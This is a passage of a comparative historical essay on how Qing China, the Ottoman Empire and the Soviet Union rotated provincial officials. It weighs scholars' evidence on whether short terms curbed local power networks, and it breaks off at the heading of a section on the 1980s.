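To help him deal with these people, a magistrate brought private secretaries, experts in law or taxation whom he paid himself. They could read a clerk's draft and tell him if something was wrong with it. Because they worked for him and not for the county, he could take them to his next post. They gave him some protection against his own staff, but they were usually outsiders too, and they could not learn from the tax code which landowner had hidden a field.

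Qing officials and educated men generally described clerks and runners as corrupt parasites on the public. They had good reason to complain, but also to exaggerate, since a magistrate who had failed to collect his taxes could blame the clerks. Most of the surviving accounts came from men of the magistrate's class.

Reed (2000), in *Talons and Teeth*, used the archive of Ba County in Sichuan to study the clerks and runners. He argues that they developed their own orderly procedures for running the office. These procedures were often illegal, but the county could not have functioned without them.

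Both views can explain the same facts. For much of the late nineteenth century, the law allowed Ba County 69 runners, but the county always employed far more. A critic could see the extra men as parasites who lived on illegal fees, but the legal number may have been too small for the work, in which case someone had to hire more men and find money to pay them. Reed's findings do not rule out extortion by the clerks, because an office can follow orderly rules for sharing out fees and still charge the public too much. The clerks also wrote many of the records in the archive and had no reason to make themselves look disorderly.

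Weber concluded that real power had passed to these permanent subordinates. Liu and Zhang found that examination graduates did better than other magistrates in the same county, which suggests that Weber exaggerated. If the clerks had controlled everything, it would not have mattered who the magistrate was.

Still, the people who stayed had much of what makes up a local power base. They had private knowledge, an income from fees, and often a say in who joined them. But a clerk had no army, little prospect of high office, and no influence beyond the county border. Short terms thus left local power divided among more than a thousand counties, where corrupt clerks could cheat the dynasty of taxes for decades but were unlikely to overthrow it.

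### When governors-general raised their own armies

The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 gave provincial leaders much more power. Before it, the court had limited a governor-general's military strength. He nominally commanded the regular army in his provinces, but he directly commanded fewer troops than the provincial commander-in-chief below him. In peacetime he needed the emperor's permission to move soldiers. He also needed Beijing's approval to spend more than a thousand taels (Chinese ounces) of silver on weapons, and he could not appoint middle-ranking officers in most provinces.

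The regular army could not defeat the Taiping, so the court let provincial leaders raise new forces. Zeng Guofan's Hunan Army, the largest of them, grew to 120,000 men. Governors and governors-general appointed the commanders of these armies by letter, apparently without asking the emperor or the Ministry of War first.

Governors and governors-general also found new money in the *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit. The tax went to special bureaus instead of the provincial treasury, whose head answered to the Ministry of Revenue. Governors and governors-general chose the men who ran the bureaus and decided how to spend the money. In 1857 the court ordered the provinces to report on it twice a year, but regular reports began only in the 1870s, and their figures were imprecise.

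Many historians have concluded that Beijing had lost control of regional power. Zeng and his successors had soldiers who were loyal to them, money that the court could not count, and jobs to give to their followers. Li Hongzhang, who had served under Zeng, raised his own army in Anhui. He became governor-general of Zhili, the province around Beijing, in 1870 and held the post until 1895, with a break for mourning, although the average tenure there was 3.4 years.

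Chu and Saywell disagree with this conclusion. They argue that the court kept control because it still decided who became a governor-general and who lost the post. It also took back some of what it had given away:

- In 1863 it set fixed amounts that each province had to send to the capital every year.
- In 1868 and 1869 it halved the number of posts open to men who had qualified through military service.
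- It gave commanders of the new armies ranks in the regular army, which put them under Beijing's control and required them to appear before the emperor.

These measures show that the court was trying to regain control, but they are weaker evidence that it succeeded. Chu and Saywell warn that practice did not always follow Qing regulations. The court would also have had little reason to restrict these appointments if governors had not been making so many of them.

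The tenure figures favour Chu and Saywell. Between the 1840s and the 1870s, when regional power was supposedly growing, governors-general spent less total time in office than in any other period. Unlike Li, most of them did not settle into their provinces. Li's post was also unusual because Zhili had no separate governor to watch him, though the court in Beijing was close enough to do so itself.

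Conflicts between the court and powerful officials are a better test of its control. Zeng disbanded most of his army after it captured the Taiping capital in 1864, although he could have tried to use it against the dynasty. The court removed Li from Zhili after China lost a war with Japan in 1895, and he left without a fight. Both men had the means to resist but obeyed, which suggests that Beijing had not yet lost control of them.

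In 1900, however, the court declared war on the foreign powers, and several governors-general in the south refused to take part. They made their own agreements with foreign consuls to keep the peace in their provinces. Li, one of those who refused, had been governor-general in Guangzhou for only a few months, so his independence could hardly have come from a power base he had built there. He already had his reputation, his allies and a history of dealing with foreign governments when he arrived.

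## How did Ottoman rotation work, and what weakened it?

The Ottoman government appointed cavalrymen, governors and judges for a term, dismissed them, and usually left them without a post for months or years before reappointing them. Dismissal was routine and did not mean disgrace. Most men earned little or nothing while they waited, and only the government could give them another post, so they had good reason to keep its favour.

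### Cavalrymen

A timar was a grant of revenue from state land. The cavalryman who held one collected taxes from his villages, kept order there, and went to war with his retinue when the sultan called.

According to Barkey, when a cavalryman lost his timar, his villages went into a government reserve for new grants. He still had to go on campaign, and if he fought well he could qualify for a larger timar. The sultan eventually issued an order entitling him to one, but he had to find a suitable vacancy himself. This took so long that applicants offered gifts and bribes to speed it up. Cavalrymen spent three to seven years without land, and those who still had none by then became commoners. Many nevertheless gave up a timar willingly because they hoped the next would be bigger, as it often was while the empire was expanding.

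Because this cycle depended on state ownership of the land, the sultans tried to turn private estates into state land. Some families had protected their property by placing it in pious foundations, and the government broke up some of these foundations. During Suleyman I's reign, the number of villages belonging to foundations fell around Ankara, Bursa, Kütahya and Afyon, while the amount of timar land grew.

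Where landed families were too strong to dispossess, the government sometimes shared an estate's revenue with them. In the Balkans, it let Christian lords become timar holders without converting to Islam if they gave up their feudal rights.

Barkey used registers of timar grants to measure how often cavalrymen moved. In the three years she sampled (1572, 1576 and 1582), an average of 45 percent of the cavalrymen rotated. If that rate had held every year, a cavalryman would have kept a timar for a little over two years on average.

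### Governors

A governor-general ruled a province, and the governors under him ruled its districts. Their terms became much shorter between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Barkey cites the historian Metin Kunt's finding that terms of three years or more were rare by the 1580s and even rarer by the 1630s. In the 1630s, close to 60 percent of governors-general lost their posts within a year. Governors also waited longer between posts. They usually moved within the same general region, though, so they could still use some of what they had learned.

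A governor-general could count on his income only while he held office, as Sanders notes in *By the Numbers*. But the government usually gave him a new post fairly quickly and assigned him other revenues in the meantime. Ordinary governors got less help. Many grand viziers, the sultan's chief ministers, had waited between posts themselves, but once in power they imposed rotation on others.

Kanizsa, a fortress and province on the Hungarian frontier with the Habsburgs, had 57 administrators between 1600 and 1690, according to *Kanije Eyaleti İdarecileri* (Altı and Başkutlu, 2020). That is an average of about nineteen months each. After a few days, the grand vizier replaced the first administrator with Tiryaki Hasan Pasha, a more experienced man who had been in command at Szigetvár, another fortress in Hungary, for about twenty years.

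In 1601 Hasan held Kanizsa through a Habsburg siege of more than two months. He then moved to other posts, but in 1603 the garrison petitioned for his return and the government sent him back. Hasan's soldiers had become attached to him in a short time, and the government probably agreed because it needed a loyal garrison on a dangerous frontier.

### Judges

A kadi was a judge who also supervised charitable foundations, enforced official prices and helped allot taxes. He applied Islamic law as well as the sultan's orders, so part of his authority did not come from the sultan. Barkey thinks the government moved kadis partly to offset this independence. In some earlier Islamic cities, such as Nishapur in Iran, a few families of scholars had controlled the office for long periods.

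Kadis' terms fell from three years to two, then to twenty months, and by the eighteenth century to eighteen months, while the waits between posts became very long. According to *Judiciary and Wealth in the Ottoman Empire, 1689–1843* (Dörtok Abacı, Akiba and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary kadi in Anatolia could expect to wait 51 months in the first half of the eighteenth century. Most kadis in the Balkans waited between 25 and 60 months. A kadi who served eighteen months and then waited 51 would have worked for only about a quarter of his career.

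A kadi waiting for a post was supposed to live in Istanbul, attend a weekly council and continue his training. His mentor had to certify that he had become better qualified. These rules made the wait look like preparation for a better post, but they also kept him in an expensive city, away from his old district.

The appointment registers for Rashid, an Egyptian port also known as Rosetta, show the cycle in individual careers. *Ruznamçe Kayıtlarına Göre Reşid Kazası ve Kadıları* (Tak, 2025) covers 184 entries from 1663 to 1891. In the earliest entry, the government chose a kadi called Ahmed, who had previously served in Mansura. He had been out of office for 34 months and had spent a year in Istanbul, and he still had to wait six months for the current kadi to leave. His term was two years, but the government later added three months because he was learned and experienced.

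Two years remained the most common term at Rashid even after terms elsewhere had become shorter. Where the registers give a kadi's previous post, it was always in Egypt. Rashid's kadis moved often, but they seem to have stayed within one province whose customs they knew.

Barkey warns that there are no reliable statistics for the whole empire on how many posts rotated and how many passed from father to son. Philipp (2009) noted that historians had not even compiled a carefully researched list of the governors of Ottoman Syria. The surviving figures cover different kinds of officials in different decades. They show that officials often moved quickly, but not how much this varied between provinces.

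### Did rotation keep the provinces quiet?

Barkey argues that rotation gave peasants little reason to join a landholder in revolt. They had even less reason if he squeezed money out of them before he left. A kadi settled peasants' disputes with other officials, so he might have become their ally, but he too soon left, and he often overcharged them.

Court records partly support this argument. They contain evidence of discontent among both landholders and peasants, but little sign that the two groups acted together.

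But by 1600 bandits were widespread in rural Anatolia, and some of their leaders commanded thousands of men. The bandits included landless peasants, rebellious students, mutinous soldiers and men from officials' retinues. Barkey emphasises that their leaders wanted government posts and did not try to overthrow the state. Grand viziers made some of these leaders governors in wartime, then removed them by force after the campaign.

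Rotation may therefore have influenced what armed men fought for more than how much they fought. It may even have created more bandits, because officials enlarged their retinues to compete for favour, and a man who lost his post would have had trouble paying his followers.

### What short terms cost the provinces

Officials with little time in a district often took what they could from it, as economic theory predicts. Barkey found many complaints that cavalrymen exploited their villages quickly and gave almost nothing back. She also quotes an Ottoman text that urged long appointments for governors-general, arguing that insecure officials were likely to act unjustly.

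Kadis had an especially strong reason to overcharge because they lived on court fees instead of a salary. The official fee scales did not rise between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, although prices rose severalfold. Dörtok Abacı and colleagues think kadis probably charged more than the scales allowed, to make up for inflation, shorter terms and longer waits. The Ottoman traveller Evliya Çelebi wrote that some judgeships brought in a certain sum "in justice" and twice as much "in injustice".

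Most kadis did not become rich. Dörtok Abacı and colleagues examined inventories of judges' estates and found modest to moderate wealth. Judges in high-ranking posts left more property than those in ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after subtracting debts. Judges may have used much of their fee income to support themselves in the years between posts, though the inventories also would not show anything they had spent or given away.

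Complaints alone do not prove that short terms caused the extortion, since hereditary lords in Europe also exploited their peasants. The argument is more convincing for kadis, whose fees from eighteen months in office might have to last almost six years.

In December 1839 the government announced fixed salaries for public officials and required them to swear not to take bribes. Kırmızı (2005), in *Rulers of the Provincial Empire*, notes that an 1856 decree repeated the demand for regular pay, so the first announcement had probably not solved the problem.

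### Distrust or too many candidates?

Rotation also shared out scarce posts and saved the treasury money. The history of the kadis suggests that these practical motives were sometimes stronger than distrust.

In the sixteenth century, many peasants left the land for religious schools because they saw education as their only way to rise. The graduates expected posts, and the government feared unrest if they didn't get them. In 1597 it ordered new candidates to wait three years for an appointment. It also created more judicial districts, but the number of candidates kept growing. Around 1800 there were 5,000 to 6,000 men in the profession but only about 1,000 posts.

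According to Akiba (2005), kadis (judges) served short terms so that no one man could monopolise an office and as many candidates as possible got a turn. The timing fits the second purpose better, because terms became shorter as the queue of candidates grew, and there is no similar evidence that judges were becoming more dangerous to the sultan.

Distrust better explains how the government treated governors, who commanded troops. Barkey believes that it used different schedules for governors and governors-general to make them compete. But the government may have reappointed governors-general quickly just because it needed experienced commanders.

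Magiya, Popescu and Tezcür (2024), in *All the Sultan's Men*, collected data on all Ottoman and Turkish governors from 1875 to 2019 and found that governors stayed in their posts longer under more democratic governments. The researchers suggest that authoritarian rulers feel less secure and so trust their governors less. Earlier sultans may also have rotated officials out of distrust, but democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, and the study does not cover judges or cavalrymen.

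### How officials got around rotation

A governor could take his retinue with him and also rely on allies in the capital. *Career Trajectories of Ottoman Pashas of Buda* (Demirel, 2025) describes how a Bosnian faction led by the Sokollu family competed with an Albanian faction for high posts in the late sixteenth century, including the governor-generalship of Buda, the most important post in Ottoman Hungary. A member of such a faction would have kept his allies in Istanbul when he was moved to another province.

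Senior judges could nominate candidates for posts, which helped them build their own patronage networks. By the eighteenth century, a few great families had considerable influence over who rose in the profession.

Some landholders avoided rotation by bargaining with the government or bribing its officials. Barkey argues that even these exceptions strengthened the sultan, because people had to ask him for them. But if both rotation and exemption from it count as signs of control, it is hard to say what would count as a sign of weakness. The exceptions may have strengthened the sultan when he could have refused them, but a family that kept its land because the government could not take it limited his power.

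From the end of the seventeenth century, many kadis no longer lived where they were posted, but sent deputies to do the work and took a share of the fees. *Farming Out Judicial Offices in the Ottoman Empire, c. 1750–1839* compares this practice with tax farming, in which a government sells the right to collect a tax. The deputies became important power holders in the provinces, according to *The Bureaucratization and Modernization of the Naib in the Ottoman Empire*. The government kept rotating the kadis, but for many of them a new appointment now meant a new source of income, while a deputy got to know the district.

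### The end of the timar

Changes in warfare did more than bargaining to end rotation among landholders. The timar had supported cavalry, but the Ottoman army needed more infantry with muskets in its war with the Habsburgs from 1593 to 1606. The government hired mercenaries, and cavalrymen became less useful. According to Barkey, the timar was abandoned after Murad IV (1623–40) reorganised it. Large landholders fought off their rivals and stayed on their land, while small ones dropped out of the system.

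The treasury needed cash to pay soldiers, and tax farming could provide it in advance. In 1695 the treasury began to sell some tax farms for the buyer's lifetime, in return for a large initial payment and smaller annual ones. A sultan who moved the buyer after two years would have found it hard to sell the next tax farm at a good price. Many buyers lived in Istanbul and left collection to men in the provinces.

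This gave provincial notables, the wealthy and well-connected men of a district, a steady source of income and influence. The government also needed them to supply troops and money for its wars. They now had much of what the cavalrymen had lacked under rotation, including time to gather followers.

### Egypt: governors who left and beys who stayed

Tak notes that the Ottomans kept part of Egypt's existing system of government when they conquered it in 1517. By the eighteenth century, the mamluk beys ran much of the local administration. Mamluks were originally slave soldiers, and the leading beys headed large households of mamluks and other followers. The Ottoman government appointed a governor above the beys, but he usually stayed only briefly.

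*Ottoman Egypt in the mid eighteenth century* (Engel, 2017) examines how the beys came to challenge the governor. They held important offices, such as command of the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, which brought them money and authority. They also tried to direct tax revenue to their own households. The governor was responsible for a province that owed Istanbul a yearly tribute, but the beys knew its finances better than he did and could expect to outlast him. They also had soldiers, unlike Chinese county clerks, who had a similar advantage over their magistrates in knowledge and tenure.

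Ali Bey al-Kabir, the head of the Kazdağlı household, became *şeyhülbeled*, or leading bey, in 1760. He kept that office until 1772, long enough to deal with several short-term governors. In 1768 he began an uprising against the sultan's government. The Ottomans went to war with Russia that year, and the war cost more than twice their annual budget. The beys also negotiated directly with European consuls, hoping to profit from opening trade through Suez.

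The uprising was over by 1772. Engel argues that the beys did not establish an autonomous government in the eighteenth century, though their ambitions led to semi-autonomous rule in the nineteenth. They fought each other constantly, which probably helped the sultan more than rotating governors did.

Engel treats short-tenured governors as part of a wider decentralisation of the empire, so short terms were not the only cause of the beys' power. A governor who stayed for ten years might have learned enough to control the beys, but he might also have joined them.

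### Constantine: governors who settled

Governors of Constantine, in eastern Algeria, often stayed long enough to settle. They answered to the dey of Algiers, who ruled Algeria under the sultan's nominal authority. *Dependent Power* (Sanders 2019) covers their careers from 1567 to 1837. The first five governors held office for a combined eighty years. Elsewhere in the empire, only 4 to 6 percent of comparable officials served longer than the standard three years.

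Many of Constantine's governors married into powerful local families, although Ottoman rules forbade it. Ahmed Bey el-Colli, a Turkish officer who governed from 1756 to 1771, had married into two such families, one of which controlled the land route between Algiers and Constantine. Ahmed kept the province mostly peaceful and built markets, housing and a new barracks.

Sanders concludes that the most successful governors were Turkish soldiers with strong local ties. Their marriages may have kept them in office, but governors who stayed longer also had more time to marry and make allies. Sanders's sources, mainly chronicles and travellers' accounts, give few details about many of the governors who left quickly.

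Local notables could influence a governor's appointment and removal. In 1679, after several years of violence under Dali Bey, they complained to the dey, who had him executed. In 1806 they paid the dey to appoint Hossein Bey, the son of a popular former governor. But the janissaries, the Ottoman infantry on whom the dey depended, blamed Hossein for a military defeat and demanded his death. The dey had him strangled after one year in office.

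Hossein was a *kuluğlu*, the son of a Turkish father and a local mother. Six such men governed Constantine, and five of them died in battle, went into exile or were assassinated. The sample is small, but being born into a local family seems to have been more dangerous for a governor than marrying into one. The janissaries were more willing to support Turks who had risen through their own ranks.

Terms were short between 1792 and 1826, when eighteen governors lost their posts during years of plague and famine, most often by assassination. The last governor, Hadj Ahmed Bey, held power from 1826 until the French captured the city in 1837. He was also a *kuluğlu*, and he married into leading families seven times.

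## Did Soviet reshuffles break up local party networks?

Soviet leaders had no fixed schedule for moving the men who ruled the regions. In practice, each region's ruler was the first secretary of its party committee, called an obkom. The committee formally elected him, but officials in Moscow chose the candidate and could transfer or dismiss him whenever they liked.

### The office that chose the secretaries

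Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the party in April 1922. The post put him in charge of the Secretariat, which assigned party officials to their jobs. Regional secretaries led delegations to the party congress, which elected the Central Committee, which in turn elected the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country. A secretary who owed his post to Stalin had good reason to bring delegates who would vote for Stalin's side. By moving officials, Stalin could also take them away from a rival's following and add them to his own.

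Appointments do not fully explain Stalin's rise, because his policies also won him support and his rivals made mistakes. He did not trust the men who had risen under him. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

The Central Committee's department for party organs was the main personnel office for the regions in the 1950s. Titov describes its work from party archives in *The role of the department for party organs in centre-periphery relations*. In January 1954 it handled 2,235 senior appointments and kept records on another 4,539 posts. Its staff made 545 inspection trips to the regions in 1955, each lasting 3 to 40 days. They also looked into some of the complaints sent to Moscow and settled quarrels between local officials. Titov calls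 the men who ran this work Khrushchev's viceroys, because Khrushchev rarely met regional secretaries one to one.

The Qing Ministry of Personnel filled posts in ordinary counties by drawing lots, but the Soviet department chose each official itself. Most of the department's senior staff had worked in regional committees, so they knew how a region could hide its failures, but they also had friends in the regions.

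In 1958 and 1959 officials in Kalmykia, on the Caspian steppe, complained to Moscow that their new first secretary, Zhezlov, was giving the best posts to his Russian friends. Zhezlov came from a neighbouring region. The Moscow official who was supposed to supervise Kalmykia became his ally and told him what the complainants had said. Moscow still removed Zhezlov in February 1959.

### Why local officials protected one another

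The political scientist Merle Fainsod thought the Soviet economy made family circles almost unavoidable because Moscow set demanding production targets, supplies were always short, success brought large rewards, and failure could bring severe punishment (summarised in Oliver, *Turnover and "Family Circles" in Soviet Administration*).

Suppose a tractor factory is about to miss its annual target. The director may lose his job, the first secretary will have to explain a failure in his region, and the local inspector will have to explain why he gave no warning. All three are better off if the report to Moscow shows that the factory met its plan, even if it did not. They may also be able to prevent the shortfall by getting steel from a friend in another ministry.

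Smolensk shows how far such reports could differ from the facts. Moscow's inspectors visited in December 1959 and found that the region's meat deliveries had fallen from 51,000 tons in 1957 to 40,800 in 1958. To meet its obligations, the region had bought 212,000 pigs and 123,000 tons of grain from other regions. The inspectors also accused local officials of inflating their figures. The first secretary, P. I. Doronin, had to go to Moscow for an official talk but kept his post until 1961.

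Titov suggests that Doronin escaped because of good news from Riazan, a region that a Central Committee meeting praised that same month for its success in farming. Less than a year later, a much larger fraud came to light there. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) describes it as one of the most notorious cases of falsified data in Soviet history. The region's first secretary, Aleksei Larionov, had been at the centre of a national campaign to produce more meat. Moscow's inspectors could discover false reports, but leaders who had staked their reputations on higher output had little wish to look for them.

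### Clients who moved with their patron

In March 1937 Stalin complained to the Central Committee that some first secretaries took their circle of associates with them when they were transferred, so the move did not separate them as it should have. *Speech in Reply to Debate* (Stalin, 1937) names two. Mirzoyan, the party leader in Kazakhstan, had brought thirty to forty of his "own" people from his earlier posts in Azerbaijan and the Urals. Vainov had brought more than a dozen from the Donets coalfield to Yaroslavl. Both had given these people responsible posts.

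Stalin suspected that Mirzoyan and Vainov wanted some independence from local officials as well as from Moscow. He said the members of such a group praised each other, avoided criticism in public, and sent Moscow empty reports of success. He asked what would happen to the secretaries' followers if the two men had to move again. Ottoman governors had taken their retinues from province to province in much the same way.

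Stalin's solution was to appoint local people. This would have prevented a newcomer from bringing his own men and having a following from the day he arrived, but it would have made him depend on local officials who had worked together for years and had their own failures to hide.

Stalin had an interest in making ordinary favouritism look sinister in this speech, and in *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work* (1937), delivered at the same meeting, he argued for a wider purge. He called Mirzoyan and Vainov "not the worst in our midst", yet both were later arrested and shot. But the practice he described was real, and Khrushchev also followed it. Titov finds that Khrushchev filled many senior posts in the department for party organs with men from Ukraine, where he had been party leader. One of them, V. M. Churaev, had run the party in the Kharkov region and went on to head the Russian department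 and then the one for the other republics.

### From Stalin's last years to Khrushchev's fall

Regional first secretaries moved often after the Second World War, but mostly within the same group of men. Fedorov (2018), in *Rotation of First Secretaries of Regional Committees of the All-Union Communist Party*, finds that newcomers replaced only about a third of the regional leadership between 1946 and 1952. Most moves were between regions, or to Moscow and back, partly because there was a shortage of qualified people.

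Moscow held back transfers until the end of 1948, then moved secretaries much more often as it tried to solve economic problems and prepare for a party congress. It replaced a region's whole leadership in at least two dozen cases, but only four of these purges turned into repression.

The most notorious of these purges began in Leningrad in 1949. Stalin's police also pursued Leningrad officials who had taken jobs elsewhere. N. V. Solov'ev, a former head of the Leningrad regional government, was running Crimea when Moscow dismissed him that August. According to *Structures of Trust after Stalin* (Gorlizki 2013), the official reason was that he had lost the Central Committee's political trust, and the authorities later shot him. Stalin evidently did not believe that moving Solov'ev to Crimea had ended his ties to Leningrad, but the charges in these purges were invented, so they are not evidence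 of how strong the ties were.

After Stalin died in March 1953, Khrushchev took charge of the Secretariat and used it as Stalin had. In three years, his side replaced 45 of the 84 regional and republic first secretaries who answered directly to the Central Committee, according to a count cited in *Региональная власть в СССР в переходный период* (Khlevniuk 2007), a study of regional power in the 1950s. Khlevniuk considers this an important reason for Khrushchev's victory over his rivals. In June 1957 a majority of the party's top leaders tried to remove Khrushchev, but the Central Committee, which included many regional secretaries, took his side.

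Khrushchev kept moving secretaries after he had won power. Rigby (1978), in *The Soviet Regional Leadership*, counts how often the top party post in each region of the Russian republic changed hands between 1953 and 1961. It changed hands twice in 33 regions, three times in 16, and four times in three. There were about seventy regions, so most had at least three leaders in eight years. Some of the men Khrushchev chose had disappointed him, and he promoted others because they had done well.

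In October 1961 a party congress made turnover on party committees compulsory. At each election, new members had to take at least a quarter of the seats on the Central Committee, a third on republic and regional committees, and half on city and district committees. Members could normally serve at most three terms in a row, although a committee could exempt a leader of recognised authority if three-quarters of the voters agreed.

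These quotas were only a limited threat to a first secretary. They covered whole committees, which included farm chairmen, factory managers and workers, so he could meet them by replacing other people. A regional committee's term was two years, so three terms would have given him six years even without an exemption. The party abolished the quotas and the term limit in the spring of 1966, less than five years after adopting them. But every official could see from the rules that the leadership wanted him to move on eventually.

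In November 1962 Khrushchev divided most regional committees in two, one for industry and one for agriculture. He mainly wanted the party to manage the economy more closely, because harvests were poor and the government had just raised food prices. The division also split the staff of each divided region between two first secretaries. In the Donetsk region the two were quarrelling by December, and Petr Shelest, a senior Ukrainian party official, had to settle their disputes.

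Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the Central Committee reunited the regional committees a month later. Titov thinks the division had turned regional secretaries against him because it made them responsible for an economy in trouble. In *Dismantling an Innovation*, Chotiner (1985) found more mixed opinions in the party press of those weeks. Some regional officials still wanted the party to manage production in detail, apparently unaware that the leadership was about to end the division. Officials had to be careful about what they wrote in the press, so neither their support nor their silence reliably shows what most secretaries thought.

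The division created a second set of allies and enemies in Kirov, a region northeast of Moscow, and the grudges remained after the two committees merged. Three senior officials of the agricultural committee had backed their first secretary, Petukhov, in the disputes of 1962–64. When the reunited committee held its elections, these three received the most opposing votes, according to *Too Much Trust* (Gorlizki 2010).

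### What the turnover figures measure

Fainsod believed that Moscow moved officials quickly to break up family circles. In a study of Leningrad, David Cattell agreed that the turnover was planned, and found that it affected heads of city agencies as well as party leaders. But he found that Leningrad officials still relied on personal relationships to settle disputes and get things done. Those relationships probably would not have survived if planned turnover had been breaking up local groups.

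Other scholars doubted that Moscow moved officials to break up local networks. Alfred Meyer agreed that turnover could weaken local chiefs, but pointed out that many organisations move promising managers around to train and test them. John Armstrong, who followed the careers of Ukrainian officials, thought it unlikely that Moscow moved first secretaries to prevent rival centres of power. Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington thought the leadership tolerated family circles because they helped distribute scarce supplies. In their view, turnover mainly kept officials from adopting the narrow interests of one department, or from delaying an order until their superiors gave up.

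Oliver pointed out that a turnover rate measures how often a post changes hands, but not where the new official comes from. If a city's housing chief and transport chief swap jobs every two years, turnover is very high, but both men keep their friends in the city.

He therefore traced the careers of leading officials in the city of Moscow from 1950 to 1971, using local newspapers and official bulletins. For most of this period, he counted officials as insiders if they had worked for the Moscow organisation for at least five years in at least two posts. The table covers about two hundred appointments made after March 1953.

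| Post in Moscow, 1953–71 | Appointments | Insiders | Outsiders | Career unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City party secretary | 28 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Head of a city party department | 41 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Officer of the city government's executive committee | 32 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Head of a city government agency | 108 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Moscow's first secretaries served just over three years on average, which was typical for regional leaders. But party secretaries promoted from inside the city had already worked there for more than nine years on average. Four of the seven men Oliver classed as outsiders had also held city posts before. In construction, the same few men swapped the top jobs among themselves for about twenty years.

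Khrushchev's takeover of Moscow is a harder test, because he wanted to remove his predecessor's supporters. He became the region's first secretary in December 1949 and within a year had replaced all the city's party secretaries and 90 percent of its department heads. Yet only three of the 69 new appointees from this period were identifiable outsiders, and at least two-thirds of the appointees to each type of post came from within the organisation. Oliver concludes that Khrushchev destroyed the old machine by removing its leaders, then built his own by promoting the people below them.

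This suggests that a reshuffle could break clients' ties to their patron but leave their ties to each other intact. A clerk who had served under the old chief now owed his promotion to the new one, but he still knew his colleagues.

The evidence from other cities is more limited. Oliver looked at the holders of the top two posts in Moscow, eleven other large cities and their surrounding regions, and found that 33 of 40 had spent most of their careers locally. But these men served between 1965 and 1970, after Khrushchev's successors had begun to favour local candidates, so we can infer little from them about the years when turnover was highest. Moscow also had a much larger pool of experienced officials than a remote farming region, which might have had to take an outsider.

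Long acquaintance does not prove that officials protected one another, either. At a party meeting in 1965, one participant blamed quarrels among Moscow's construction chiefs for delays in building housing. It is hard to judge from the surviving evidence how common such rivalries were. *About the Project*, the University of Manchester's description of a research programme on Soviet regional politics, notes that networks usually came to light during scandals. Historians therefore know most about the groups whose secrets came out.

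### Brezhnev let secretaries stay

Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev as party leader, promised officials "trust in cadres", meaning that competent people could expect to keep their jobs. Ivan Kapitonov ran the personnel department from 1964 to 1983. Its main branch had had five heads in the eleven years before that. Brezhnev had also seen Khrushchev frighten officials with constant reshuffles and still lose power. In most autocracies, though, rulers who reshuffled their officials tended to last longer.

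Regional secretaries became more prominent in the Central Committee, which could remove Brezhnev. Rigby finds that its full members included 36 first secretaries from the Russian republic when it was elected in 1966 and 60 when it was elected in 1976. The party leader could appoint these secretaries, but he also needed their support.

Trust in officials had limits, especially if they were a rival's clients. In July 1965 the Central Committee publicly criticised the Kharkov party organisation for its recruitment and training. Kharkov was the main power base of Nikolai Podgorny, another of the top leaders, and Rigby considers the criticism the most severe attack in a campaign against Podgorny's group.

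Gorlizki argues in *Too Much Trust* that Brezhnev relied on lasting personal relationships because they made a cumbersome system easier to run. Officials had always used such relationships to meet their targets, but under Brezhnev they could do so with less fear because party doctrine now approved of trust. Gorlizki examined three regions and found that their leaders had room to build networks, but had to respect seniority and could no longer bully colleagues as freely as before.

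T. K. Mal'bakhov had spent his whole career in Kabardino-Balkaria, in the north Caucasus, before he became its first secretary. In 1969 a critic wrote to Moscow accusing him of favouring men from Tersk, his home district. The critic was no friend of Mal'bakhov's, but he supplied fourteen pages of detail when Moscow asked for evidence. Years later, a friend of Mal'bakhov's admitted in a tribute to him that "a certain group" had influenced his appointments. The Chinese rule of avoidance was meant to prevent this kind of home-district following.

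Zolotukhin, who came to Krasnodar from another region in January 1966, had much less freedom. He could not replace any of his fellow secretaries on the regional committee until February 1969, and the man he replaced then was due to retire anyway. Eight district first secretaries took office in January 1967, and each had moved up by a single rank. In Kirov, Petukhov complained that he could influence officials only by telling them off.

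Under Stalin, some party secretaries deliberately promoted people beyond their experience, because a man who could not have won his post on merit depended on his patron to keep it. An official promoted strictly by seniority owes his secretary little, since he was next in line anyway. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk describe such over-promotion in *Substate Dictatorship*, their book on Soviet regional leaders, along with blackmail using compromising information and the exclusion of opponents from political life, according to a review by Kokosalakis (2023).

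Gorlizki and Khlevniuk call the most powerful secretaries of Stalin's time "substate dictators" and those of Brezhnev's time "party governors". By their account, secretaries became less dictatorial as their posts became safer. A secretary who stayed longer had more time to gather followers, but so did his colleagues, who had less reason to fear him than before. The three regions cannot show how common this balance was. But Kabardino-Balkaria suggests that a secretary in his homeland could still build a strong following.

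### Watching the republics

Outside Russia, Moscow usually let a member of the local nationality lead the party in each republic. He could speak to the population in its own language, and his appointment made Soviet rule look less foreign. Moscow sent an outsider, usually a Russian, to serve as second secretary, who typically supervised appointments and reported back. The arrangement combined a local leader's knowledge with an outsider's independence. The Qing had tried to do the same by giving a magistrate permanent local staff.

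The second secretary had his own weaknesses as a monitor. He might not speak the language officials used for their private arrangements, and he relied on the first secretary's people for much of his information. Rigby notes that a second secretary seldom went straight to a major job in Moscow, so he had little prospect of a major promotion if he uncovered a scandal.

Republic leaders often outlasted several of these outsiders. According to *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships*, Estonia had the same party leader from 1950 to 1978, Kyrgyzstan from 1961 to 1985, and Moldavia from 1961 to 1980. These leaders promoted their own people and allowed much illegal business. In 1969 Moscow tried to break up the network in Azerbaijan by putting Geidar Aliev, a career KGB officer, in charge of the republic. Aliev was Azerbaijani himself, so Moscow was relying on his KGB background to make him independent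 of the local party.

Long tenures for republic party leaders had begun under Stalin. Grigorii Arutinov took over the Armenian party in 1937. In July 1953, after sixteen years, he asked to leave, citing a Central Committee resolution that district secretaries should serve no more than three to five years. Nobody had applied that principle to him before, and his request was clearly prompted by the recent fall of Lavrentii Beria, the police chief under whom he had once worked. Moscow dismissed Arutinov that November for having lost its political trust.

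### The removals of the 1980s

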